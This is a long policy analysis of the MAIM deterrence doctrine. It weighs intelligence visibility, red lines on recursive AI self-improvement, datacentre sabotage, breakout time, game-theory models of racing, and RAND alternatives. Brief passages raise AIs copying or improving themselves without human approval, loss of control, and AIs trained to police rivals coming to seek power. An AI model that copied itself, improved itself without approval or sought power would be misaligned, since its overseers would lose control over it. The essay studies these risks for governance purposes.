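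An intelligence agency can usually miss fewer bids only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. As an invented example, suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for superintelligence. The agency has an 80% chance of spotting the real one and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average it will raise 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about 70% of its alarms will be wrong. If it demands stronger evidence, it might cut the false alarms to 1% per project but spot the real bid only half the time. Even a fairly good agency would often be wrong if most of the projects it watched were harmless. Leaders who believe that a missed bid would mean the end of their country will tend to accept the false alarms.

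Hendrycks and Khoja respond to concerns about poor visibility as they do to other fears of war, by arguing that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and not from MAIM. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that states can see rivals' projects well enough for deterrence to work. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article grants that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence, but thinks this matters little while security is terrible and only a few datacentres are at the frontier. That seems right about 2025, but it depends on companies staying careless about security.

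### Security that rivals can get through

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes this dependence explicit. Its "Threat of Sabotage" regime, like MAIM, needs an awkward level of security, strong enough to stop terrorists but not rival governments.

Major intelligence agencies can currently do more than criminal gangs, so it may be possible for a company to keep out criminals without keeping out state spies. That gap might not last, because AI that is good at hacking could give a small group some of the skills that only states used to have. A company that defended itself against such a group would then shut out more spies too. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect, and none wants to tell its investors that it left its systems open to Chinese spies.

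The same survey therefore discusses whether states could deliberately leave themselves exposed to attack, through a "palatable and viable version" of planting bombs under each other's datacentres. It also suggests early agreements against secret or fortified projects, such as a ban on datacentres in bunkers or submarines, and tracking the location of every AI chip before anyone has a reason to hide one. These measures would be easier to negotiate before governments see superintelligence as urgent, but governments would also have less reason to pursue them then.

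### Where to draw the line

MAIM's proponents mainly want to deter an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM, thinks this red line is too late and too vague.

A rival that waited for a recursion to begin, with AIs doing AI research by themselves to build better AIs, would be too late. AIs that can write software by themselves are already close to AIs that can do this research, and a recursion might soon produce a decisive weapon. The rival would have to notice the recursion almost at once and respond almost perfectly.

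Recursion is too vague a threshold because automation will probably increase gradually. A state could make many small advances, none alarming enough to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. And because only *fully* autonomous research counts as a recursion, a company could keep a few people approving experiments they barely understood and claim it had never started one.

Abecassis considers drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible, but sees three difficulties. AI tends to improve in many areas at once, so a better programming model is probably also a better AI researcher, and a ban would cover a lot of ordinary progress. Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do. A finished model can also gain new abilities later, from further training or better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this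 from a distance.

AI researchers see similar problems. One told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about. Another thought that an early line could block useful work, while a late one would be useless when needed. A professor from China said that most people there did not believe in an intelligence explosion. That is one person's impression, but a government would struggle to deter a rival from pursuing something the rival did not think could happen.

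The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western researchers, drew up a statement in Beijing saying that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This rule might help prevent accidents, but it would not stop a government bidding for a monopoly, because that government would give the approval itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that thousands of AIs engineering their successors would clearly justify disruption, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise apply laws that require people to be "reasonable" without defining the word exactly. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone. They expect continuing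 talks to make the lines clearer, and if talks fail, they think a state could use mild sabotage to signal that its rival had gone too far.

This reply only partly succeeds. Everyone would know if the power grid went down, so the uncertainty is mostly about the American response. With a recursion, the two sides could disagree about whether the forbidden act had happened. Courts can settle what "reasonable" means, but the United States and China have no court to settle what "fully autonomous" means. Still, vagueness has one advantage that Abecassis's critique omits. A cautious government that isn't sure where the line is may stay well away from it, whereas a builder can safely go right up to a precise line. But a government determined to race could use the vagueness to claim that it did nothing wrong.

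Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power in datacentres. Outsiders can observe both and have a better chance of stopping them. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits, because states would be deterring advanced AI development altogether.

His line would be much easier to monitor. It would reduce false alarms, but largely by forbidding harmless projects too, such as the Chinese cloud service in Arnold's example. Builders would have to give up far more than under a ban on recursion, so they would have more reason to resist. Companies have already built very large datacentres, so governments would have to tolerate those or demand their closure. If algorithms kept improving, a limit on computing power that was safe one year might be too loose the next.

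### Can verification sharpen the line?

Hendrycks and Khoja think inspections and technical checks could eventually let states enforce earlier and more exact limits than "no recursion". Abecassis considers this plan circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it may not know when sabotage is justified. To get inspections anyway, it would have to threaten things with no clear link to dangerous AI, which he regards as a kind of blackmail with no obvious precedent.

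The circle is incomplete because ordinary espionage reveals something. A state could see a huge datacentre and demand an inspection to find out what was inside. But it would then be acting on the kind of crude physical evidence that Abecassis recommends, and its first threats would target many sites where nobody was doing anything wrong.

Inspectors have more proposed methods than working technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred measures. The proposals include searching for datacentres with visual and infrared satellites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals it reviews depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need. These include chips that measure their own use, mathematical proof that a training run obeyed the rules,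 and checks that protect the owner's secrets.

Some of the missing tools are starting to appear. A government would be foolish to trust a monitoring chip supplied by its rival, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint everything that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips without a processor that both sides must trust. The method produces raw evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would still have to work out from it whether the owner had complied.

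*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the advances that worry Arnold most, which leave little physical trace. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can currently push the frontier forward, so inspectors could monitor some of the computers and researchers involved. The paper also predicts that AI will take over much of this research. If it does, monitoring human experts will reveal less, and access to the computers will matter more.

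Hendrycks and Khoja's reply about verification is promising, but it mostly concerns the future. The research paper is mainly about checking countries that have already signed an agreement, but MAIM has to work before there is one. As Arnold warns, the tools might arrive only after AI has passed the point where states needed them.

### Would an attack work, and for how long?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a government could count on sabotage, even if it had found a dangerous project and was sure that its rival had crossed the line. Nobody has tested such an attack on a major AI project. The owner could rebuild a wrecked datacentre, move the training elsewhere, or spread it over many sites so that no single target mattered much.

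A sabotage method that worked once might not work again. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that states will run out of ways to sabotage each other, as each side uses up its methods and strengthens its defences. For example, exploiting a hidden software flaw often reveals it to the victim, who then fixes it. If this happened repeatedly, a government might have only missiles left. Officials could also be slow to prepare methods before they were needed.

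Hendrycks and Khoja's argument does not require every attack to stop a rival permanently, because repeated interference could still slow it down. They think a long interruption of chip supplies is possible. This would hurt a developer that planned to expand, but it would do less to stop a recursion that was already running, because the chips in the datacentre would keep working. An attacker that bought chips from the same factories would also harm itself.

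The best evidence about physical attacks comes from the Persian Gulf. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's cloud infrastructure. The Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. The strikes knocked out two of the three separate zones in Amazon's Emirates region.

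AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption from the strikes as local and limited. Amazon normally arranges its services so that other sites can take over when one fails, and it advised customers to move their work out of the region. The article also noted that data centers are hard to hide, and that their guards and fences are meant to stop intruders, not missiles.

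The damage to the buildings lasted much longer. Amazon immediately warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites were still offline more than six months later. By then Amazon had told customers to abandon them and had given no date for recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

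Both sides of the argument can cite this. A few drones put large datacentres out of action for half a year, about as long as the American lead over China that Wildeford and Delaney described. But the computing work moved elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney would expect. Training a frontier model is harder to move than an online shop because it needs many chips working closely together, though a company with several large sites might manage it. A government that considered AI a national emergency would probably rebuild faster than a business deciding whether to return to a war zone.

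The strikes are weak evidence of whether a state would dare to attack an American or Chinese project, because Iran was already at war and hit commercial buildings in two small countries without nuclear weapons. The most worrying sign for MAIM is that a single attack prompted the Emirates to consider underground datacentres, since Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to fortify their computing facilities.

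### Is there enough time?

The attacker has to finish before the project produces something dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term "breakout time" for the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals must detect the advance and respond in less time than that. If spies need three months to notice, officials one month to agree and saboteurs another month to act, the response takes five months. That is fast enough if the breakout takes a year, but too slow if it takes eight weeks.

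Abecassis thinks a recursion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, could plausibly go too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They do not name the projections, and nobody has yet observed a recursion. Months still seem more likely than days, because the AI systems would need chips and would have to wait for experiments to finish.

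But a few months may be too short for MAIM as its proponents describe it, because a government might have to skip most rungs of the escalation ladder.

The builder also gains from every month of delay. If research ran at ten times the old speed, a rival that took five months to respond would face a project that had made more than four years' worth of progress at the old pace. Destroying the datacentre would stop further work, but the builder might have copies of its latest model elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply shows that a rival may have time to interrupt a recursion, but not that it could do so before the builder gained a large advantage.

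Rivals' chances depend heavily on how much computing the breakthrough requires. A huge new training run would give them a large target and probably some warning, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that they may have neither if a little extra training of an existing model is enough. It suggests that countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling datacentres and chip factories, as the naval powers agreed to scrap warships in 1922. They might even have to delete AIs that can automate research, though the paper acknowledges that this looks difficult to verify because the owner need hide only one copy.

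Even under an agreement to pause, the time available to catch a cheater shrinks as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that agree to stop advancing while the world's computing power keeps growing. Suppose a secret project needs 60 units of computing to reach the level where both countries stopped. If it starts when the pause begins and its hidden chips supply 5 units a month, it takes a year. If the hidden computing power available to a new project doubles every year, a project that starts one year into the pause takes six months, and one that starts after two years takes three. Inspectors who need five months to detect cheating and respond could stop the first project with seven months to spare and the second with one, but they would be too late to stop the third.

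In Gan's model, cooperation can last while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement viable until about month 32. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that cheaper monitoring would make the agreement last longer. Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats of sabotage to deter a bid for superintelligence for "some years" until verification can take over. Inspectors would have to keep getting faster for as long as the world kept making chips.

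## Would threats of sabotage prevent a race or start a conflict?

A government that can find a rival's superintelligence project and disrupt it in time can make a serious threat of sabotage. The rival might respond by slowing down and letting inspectors in, as supporters of MAIM expect, or it might speed up, fortify its datacentres or retaliate.

### How fear of sabotage could slow both sides

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to prefer a standoff to an all-out race that each side treats as a national emergency. Fear of sabotage would also give states a reason to accept inspections, because a state that can show it is not running an intelligence recursion is less likely to be attacked on suspicion.

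The delay would be useful in itself. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if a race doubles the speed of development, developers replace each generation of AI twice as quickly, so safety researchers have half as long to study it or use it in their work. Much of that work is testing whether a model is dangerous, which does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails. Legislatures and diplomats also need time, and faster AI development does little to speed up their work.

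The same paper uses a table of payoffs to argue that racing is a mistake. If neither of two states races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Only the order of these figures matters. The paper rates racing alone at 3 rather than the 4 that supporters of racing would give it, and both states racing at 1 rather than 2, because racing is dangerous and the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

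By the paper's own figures, racing is never worse than holding back, since it does equally well against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. The paper nevertheless concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. A threat of sabotage could break the tie by making it less attractive to race alone. If the payoff for racing alone fell from 3 to 2, each state would do best to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same.

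Such restraint would probably be temporary. Saboteurs can wreck a large cluster, but better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers pass today's frontier without one. *Against racing to AGI* therefore predicts that deterrence would slow AI down for a while, and argues that the extra time would be valuable mainly for what researchers and governments might do with it.

### When only missiles are left

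The standoff could also become more dangerous over time. Developers might use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in their own software, and better surveillance might keep saboteurs out. Cyberattacks have seldom done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between states with strong hacking units. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if all covert sabotage failed, only missiles would be left. A state might then fire on a datacentre where it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced model. Such a mistake could happen if the rival had begun to hide its work.

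One nuclear-armed state with no other option would be enough to create the danger, even if most rivals could still hack the project. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend an agreement against hardening datacentres, but it might not prevent this, since companies will keep improving their security anyway to protect themselves from thieves.

Deterrence also fails if the people running a project have not heard the threat or do not believe it. *Against racing to AGI* raises a worry from nuclear strategy that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Under MAIM, that could be a company executive who starts a recursion without realising that a foreign government would treat it as a grave threat.

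Another danger, according to the paper, is that states in such a standoff might train their AIs to favour their own side and police their rivals, which could encourage the systems to seek power. The paper acknowledges that states might do much of this without MAIM. It takes no position on whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the higher risk of nuclear war. This leaves the main question open, because the case for MAIM depends on deterrence being safer.

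### Does the standoff have a stable outcome?

Some critics argue that MAIM could not be stable even in theory. In game theory, a stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing course alone. Under MAD, peace is an equilibrium because any state that launched its missiles would bring about its own destruction. The critics think MAIM has no such equilibrium because a state would always do better by racing. Sabotage might fail or only delay its project, while the benefit of reaching superintelligence could be enormous or even infinite.

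The conclusion does not follow from the argument. If racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does, both will race and neither would gain by stopping alone. That is an equilibrium, though a bad one. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and choices, and finite payoffs, has at least one equilibrium if the players may choose at random. His proof does not cover an infinite prize, but any chance of winning such a prize, however small, has the same infinite expected value as certainty. A state would then have no reason to prefer racing to holding back, as long as holding back left it some chance of winning later.

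A better version of the objection is that racing might be the equilibrium. Whether it is depends on the values assumed, as a hypothetical game shows. Two states each choose whether to race, and each sabotages any rival that does. A state gains 100 if it alone succeeds, loses 100 if its rival alone succeeds, and loses 40 if sabotage ruins its own project. If both succeed, neither gains an advantage. Holding back carries no penalty in itself.

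| Chance that a project survives sabotage | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Racing is worth −12, holding back 0 | Racing is worth −32, holding back −20 | Both hold back |
| 40% | Racing is worth 16, holding back 0 | Racing is worth −24, holding back −40 | Both race |

In the top left case, the state has a 20% chance of gaining 100 and an 80% chance of losing 40, so racing is worth 20 − 32 = −12. The states switch from restraint to racing when the chance of survival passes about 29%. If a monopoly were worth ten times as much to the winner and harmed the loser ten times as much, the states would switch at about 4%.

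The critics are therefore right that a large enough prize can lead a state to race even if sabotage would probably succeed. MIRI similarly lists as a condition for deterrence that the threat must outweigh the possible net gains. Fear of losing control of a superintelligence strengthens deterrence because it makes building one less attractive.

For threats of sabotage to prevent a race, both projects must also be vulnerable. If an American project had a 20% chance of surviving and a Chinese one 40%, the United States would hold back and China would race. The odds would probably differ in this way if Chinese spies can see into American companies more easily than American spies can see into Chinese ones. Under MAD the two sides were about equally vulnerable, since a warhead does similar damage to either side's cities, but states differ much more in their ability to hack and infiltrate.

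The game assumes that each state would carry out its threat. But a state might hold back for fear of the likely retaliation, and a builder that expected this would race even if its chances of survival were much lower.

### What if halting costs as much as being sabotaged?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND response published eight days after *Superintelligence Strategy*, objects that halting harms a state as much as being sabotaged. This changes one figure in the game. If holding back also reduces a state's payoff by 40, it yields −40 against a restrained rival, while racing still yields −12. The state races because sabotage would leave it no worse off than halting, and it might win.

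This result depends on what the saboteur demands. If a state could satisfy its rivals by giving up only a recursion, its payoff from holding back would be −5 and the threat would work. With these figures, the threat works only if the state loses less than 12 by holding back. A state that wants to deter its rival may therefore have to choose between demanding something the rival would accept, such as a ban on recursion, and demanding something it can monitor, such as a limit on chips.

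Rehman and his colleagues also warned that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers gives reasons to expect such mistakes. An early attack would damage a harmless project, and repeated mistakes would weaken deterrence by teaching states that restraint does not protect them. In the game with a 20% chance of survival, if a state that holds back had a 30% chance of losing 40 to a mistaken attack, restraint would be worth −12, the same as racing. Any higher chance of a mistake would make racing the better choice.

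### Who would have started it?

The RAND researchers described threats to sabotage AI development as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and its rivals could reasonably treat the attempt as an act of war. They argue that a proportionate attack on the project would then preserve a balance of power.

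This is a fair reply if a government openly seeks a strategic monopoly. It is weaker if several private companies are building better AI to sell, and a foreign government infers that their country wants to dominate the world. That country would probably see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack on its industry. If both governments believe they are defending themselves, both can feel justified in retaliating, so their dispute over who started the conflict affects how far it escalates.

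Wildeford and Delaney note that MAIM also works only if the United States would rather give up some AI development than go to war with China. If American leaders thought that giving way would let China reach superintelligence first, the intolerability assumption implies that they too would rather risk war.

### What the models assume about losing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race more formally. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The model assumes that one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*,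 which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the other country does, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by being more likely to finish first. If that gain exceeds the shared cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating but both would do better if neither did. If the cost is larger, they are in a coordination game, where each prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it.

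With invented payoffs of 100 for A and 20 for B, and *x* = 0.25, the left side is 0.25 × 80 = 20. The table compares a shared cost below 20 with one above it.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |

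The coordination game allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. With a shared loss of 30, a country does better to accelerate if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification and common knowledge of the risks. Even if both governments fear an accident, they may still accelerate if neither knows that the other shares that fear.

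The model assumes that B is positive, so the loser still benefits as AGI spreads through the world economy. MAIM assumes instead that a country could lose its independence by losing the race. The algebra still works if B is negative. Changing B from 20 to −300 raises the left side from 20 to 100, and a shared cost of 30 no longer comes close to ending the dilemma. Both fears behind MAIM are reasons to sabotage a rival, but fear of a rival's monopoly also strengthens the urge to race, while fear of losing control of AI is a reason to slow down.

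Abraham and colleagues' model does not include sabotage, but one can roughly add the threat by assuming that it makes acceleration less effective. If the slower country's chance of finishing first rises from 0.25 to 0.45 because saboteurs concentrate on whoever accelerates, the left side falls from 100 to 20, which is below the shared cost of 30. Both countries could then hold back even if losing would be very bad. Sabotage that hit both countries equally, whatever pace they chose, would not have this effect.

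In a longer version of the model, the countries choose their pace over many rounds and earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. AGI could arrive in any round, which would end the game. Suppose each country must pick one pace and keep to it, with the original payoffs and a shared cost of 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds when a country earns at least 1.1 more per round at the baseline pace than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 10 more per round. Restraint is therefore easiest to maintain when AGI seems far away and governments have the least reason to worry about it.

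The countries could also agree that if one accelerated, the other would accelerate permanently. That threat can support cooperation, but it depends on the other country noticing the breach, and nobody can carry it out once AGI has arrived.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), does include sabotage. In the simplest version of its game, the United States and China would both enjoy the most economic growth if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for them to sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the contest less stable.

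Pre-emptive strikes probably have this effect for the reason Fearon gives about nuclear crises, where each side is tempted to attack first. The result on repeated play is more surprising, since repetition often helps rivals cooperate, as it can in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

Root gives some support to the claim that states would sabotage each other's projects, but much less to the claim that the threat of sabotage would restrain them. If deterrence worked, states would hold back and rarely have to attack, but in Root's simplest equilibrium they carry out the sabotage and forgo the growth. In versions with wonder weapons, the loser faces a military danger as well as lost growth. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which threaten both countries. Cooperation also depends on shared risks in the model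 by Abraham and colleagues.

*Nuclear fallacy*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the harshest assumption, that losing the race is fatal and victory is almost permanent. A government that believed this might launch an AGI it knew to be unsafe just to stop its rival from launching first, a situation the article calls the "suicide region". The article considers only racing and losing, however. MAIM would offer a third option, because a state that can stop its rival's project need not rush its own. But a state that expects saboteurs to reach its nearly finished system next month has a strong reason to use that system now.

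### What happens when people play it out

People in role-playing games choose their own moves instead of following a formula, and some of them attack. In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the future of AI, teams play governments such as the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. They have also found that cutting off chip supplies slows AI progress but doesn't stop it, and makes the situation less stable.

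These attacks fit the assumption that a rival's lead can become intolerable, at least to some players. They are less encouraging about deterrence, because by the time a government attacks, the prospect of an attack has already failed to restrain the leader.

The organisers of another tabletop exercise told the team playing China to treat both extinction and American dominance of AI as unacceptable, which is close to what MAIM assumes. One participant thought afterwards that China could have been bolder, and wanted to see whether it would do better by pressing for a deal early. Players in such exercises have also destroyed datacentres with non-nuclear missiles and wiped out much of the world's computing power.

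Games like these show which moves informed people think of once they accept the premise. They are weak evidence of how often a government would make the same moves, because the players risk nothing and often know much more about AI than a real cabinet would. When the organisers assign a belief to the Chinese team, the result cannot be evidence that Chinese leaders hold it.

### What a declared doctrine would add

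Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race, not from MAIM, and they are right about much of this. American and Chinese spies would misjudge each other's projects even if nobody had heard of MAIM, and a frightened government might attack without a doctrine to guide it. Testing their reply requires comparing a world where states can sabotage each other with one where they have also announced that they will.

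An announcement could help a builder avoid what its rival fears, and an agreed escalation ladder could keep a limited attack from looking like the start of a war.

An announcement would also create dangers that the race alone does not. A government that had publicly called a monopoly intolerable would look weak if it did nothing, so its leaders might attack on evidence they would otherwise have thought too thin. Engineers who expected sabotage might blame a rival for an ordinary failure. MAIM also recommends mild interference as a signal, so a state that followed it would start attacking earlier than one that waited to see whether the danger was real. If governments agreed to leave their projects exposed, a mistaken attack would be more likely to succeed.

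The doctrine also spreads the beliefs that make attacks attractive. Import AI, a newsletter, quotes RAND's finding that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for the first country. Officials who learn about MAIM also learn most of these claims. Governments need to know about a technology that might endanger them, but it matters whether their advisers present a decisive monopoly as a possibility or as a settled fact.

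Whether the doctrine helps on balance depends heavily on what governments would do without it. Suppose it makes states 20 percentage points more likely to turn to sabotage, but its rules cut the chance that the resulting conflict ends in war from 20% to 12%. If states had a 60% chance of turning to sabotage anyway, the overall risk of war would fall from 12% to 9.6%. If they had only a 20% chance, it would rise from 4% to 4.8%. These figures are invented, and they leave out any catastrophe that a slower race might prevent. But they show that the doctrine might increase the risk of war if states are otherwise unlikely to attack. It therefore matters that no government has yet publicly threatened to sabotage a superintelligence project.

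Governments could also adopt parts of MAIM without threatening sabotage. Inspections of large datacentres, talks about dangerous kinds of research, and a channel for reporting accidents would all make a mistaken attack less likely. Two of the RAND critics have since moved in this direction. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry harder to knock out rather than leave it exposed.

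## What else could states do if they fear a rival's monopoly?

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence has choices besides threatening the rival's datacentres. Most of the alternatives come from RAND publications, which acknowledge that the fear could start a war but mostly express doubt that anyone would gain a lasting monopoly. Campaigners propose another alternative, an international ban on building superintelligence.

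### Protect, threaten or reassure

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller asks how the state that is ahead in AI could keep a frightened rival from attacking its AI industry. He reasons that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives leaders a motive to attack and deterrence then fails, and he concentrates on deterrence. The rival's leaders have to compare attacking with leaving things as they are, and the leading state can influence that comparison in three ways.

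Mueller calls the first option "protect and preempt". The leading state could intercept attacks, hide or harden its facilities, or keep spare capacity at home and in allied countries. These measures are in place before a crisis, so they don't depend on the rival believing a promise or a threat. But the state pays for them in advance, and an attacker can target whatever remains exposed, such as a power line, a chip factory or the researchers themselves. Preempting means striking the rival's means of attack first, which could start a major war between the United States and China.

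Protection also deters attacks only if attacking has a downside for the attacker. The hostile state in the earlier decision rule had a 10% chance of success with covert hacking, and expected a benefit of 5 in avoided harm and a downside of 2. Defences that cut the chance of success to 3% would reduce the benefit to 1.5, less than the downside, so the state would stop. If the downside were only 0.5, it would keep trying until its chance fell below 1%.

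The second approach, "threaten and respond", is cheaper for countries that already have powerful armed forces. The threatened damage would have to extend beyond the attacker's AI industry, because a state that was losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI programme to ruin the leader's. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons do much to discourage an attack large enough to cripple American AI. They do much less to discourage small or deniable attacks. MAIM's escalation ladder begins with such attacks, though those small enough to hide may also achieve less.

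"Reassure and reward" is meant to make peace more attractive. Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similar desperation if they faced decisive defeat in the race to AGI. The United States might offer joint development, technology or greater openness about its plans. It might even leave its AI industry open to attack, so that other states could punish it for misbehaving. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends this kind of vulnerability, but Mueller doubts that it would be easy to arrange because the industry is so large and spread across private companies. Reassurance also takes time, because foreign governments judge a state's promises by its past conduct.

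A state can't fully protect its industry and also leave it vulnerable, so it has to choose between parts of these approaches. Getting better at tracing covert attacks would help with all of them. Mueller assumes only that China might find an American monopoly intolerable. Protection and retaliation don't remove a rival's fear of a monopoly, and the rival may become more afraid if it sees the leader fortifying its datacentres.

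### Making a rival's success survivable

Frelinger and Mueller develop the idea of protection into a strategy they call AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Under their plan, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as quickly as its rivals developed them. The plan is meant to avoid disaster whoever is ahead and leave American leaders with choices afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

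They argue that the race is dangerous because states expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If a country could survive coming second, it would have less reason to attack the leader. Suppose the United States had the hostile state's original figures, with an expected benefit of 20 from sabotaging a Chinese project and an expected cost of 15. Of that 20, fear of a monopoly accounts for 12 and fear of a loss of control for 8. If good countermeasures halved the harm of a Chinese monopoly but didn't reduce the danger from a loss of control, the benefit would fall to 6 + 8 = 14, which is less than the cost, and the United States would not attack. Resilience would also discourage China. If China had the same original figures but its chance of successful sabotage fell from 40% to 25%, its expected benefit would fall to 12.5, also below the cost.

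RAND's *Infinite Potential* offers some evidence that expectations matter in this way. It describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised an American president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Persuading them otherwise might not have changed their advice, however, since people who are already hawkish may be more inclined to believe in such an advantage.

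Rideout is based on the assumption that a state can tolerate a rival's lead if it is well enough prepared. Its main weakness is that preparation takes time. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of the strategy, objects that if AI began improving itself very quickly, riding out the transition might only postpone defeat. Fearon's work on nuclear deterrence partly answers this, because a country with well-hidden warheads would be dangerous to invade however inventive its enemy became. Neither hidden warheads nor a resilient AI industry offers much protection from an AI that nobody controls.

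A second difficulty is that the plan would help only the United States withstand a rival's success. China would need a rideout strategy of its own, and without one it might attack before the United States had finished hardening its industry. The blog review adds that Beijing could see the hardening itself as preparation for a bid for dominance.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a broader case for resilience, both as a way to compete and as a hedge against uncertainty about where the AI races will lead. On that view, the preparations would be worthwhile even if no rival came close to a monopoly.

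### A promise not to attack

Mazarr and his RAND co-authors found MAIM's threats neither credible nor safe. He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, much as India and Pakistan did for their nuclear installations in 1988. They would also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen. The United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others.

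Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He would therefore have the United States watch Chinese AI closely and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most of all, he wants it to build resilience, in datacentres and elsewhere, through much stronger cybersecurity, better-protected infrastructure, public training, and plans for running essential services when some of their systems have failed.

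He also thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. A resilient country could still retaliate in many ways after an attack planned with a superintelligence's help, so its rival would gain little from surprise.

How states respond depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years often passing between a discovery and its practical use. No single step would let one country dominate the others, so none would justify a war. He cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. He argues that states are unlikely to face a real monopoly, not that they would tolerate one.

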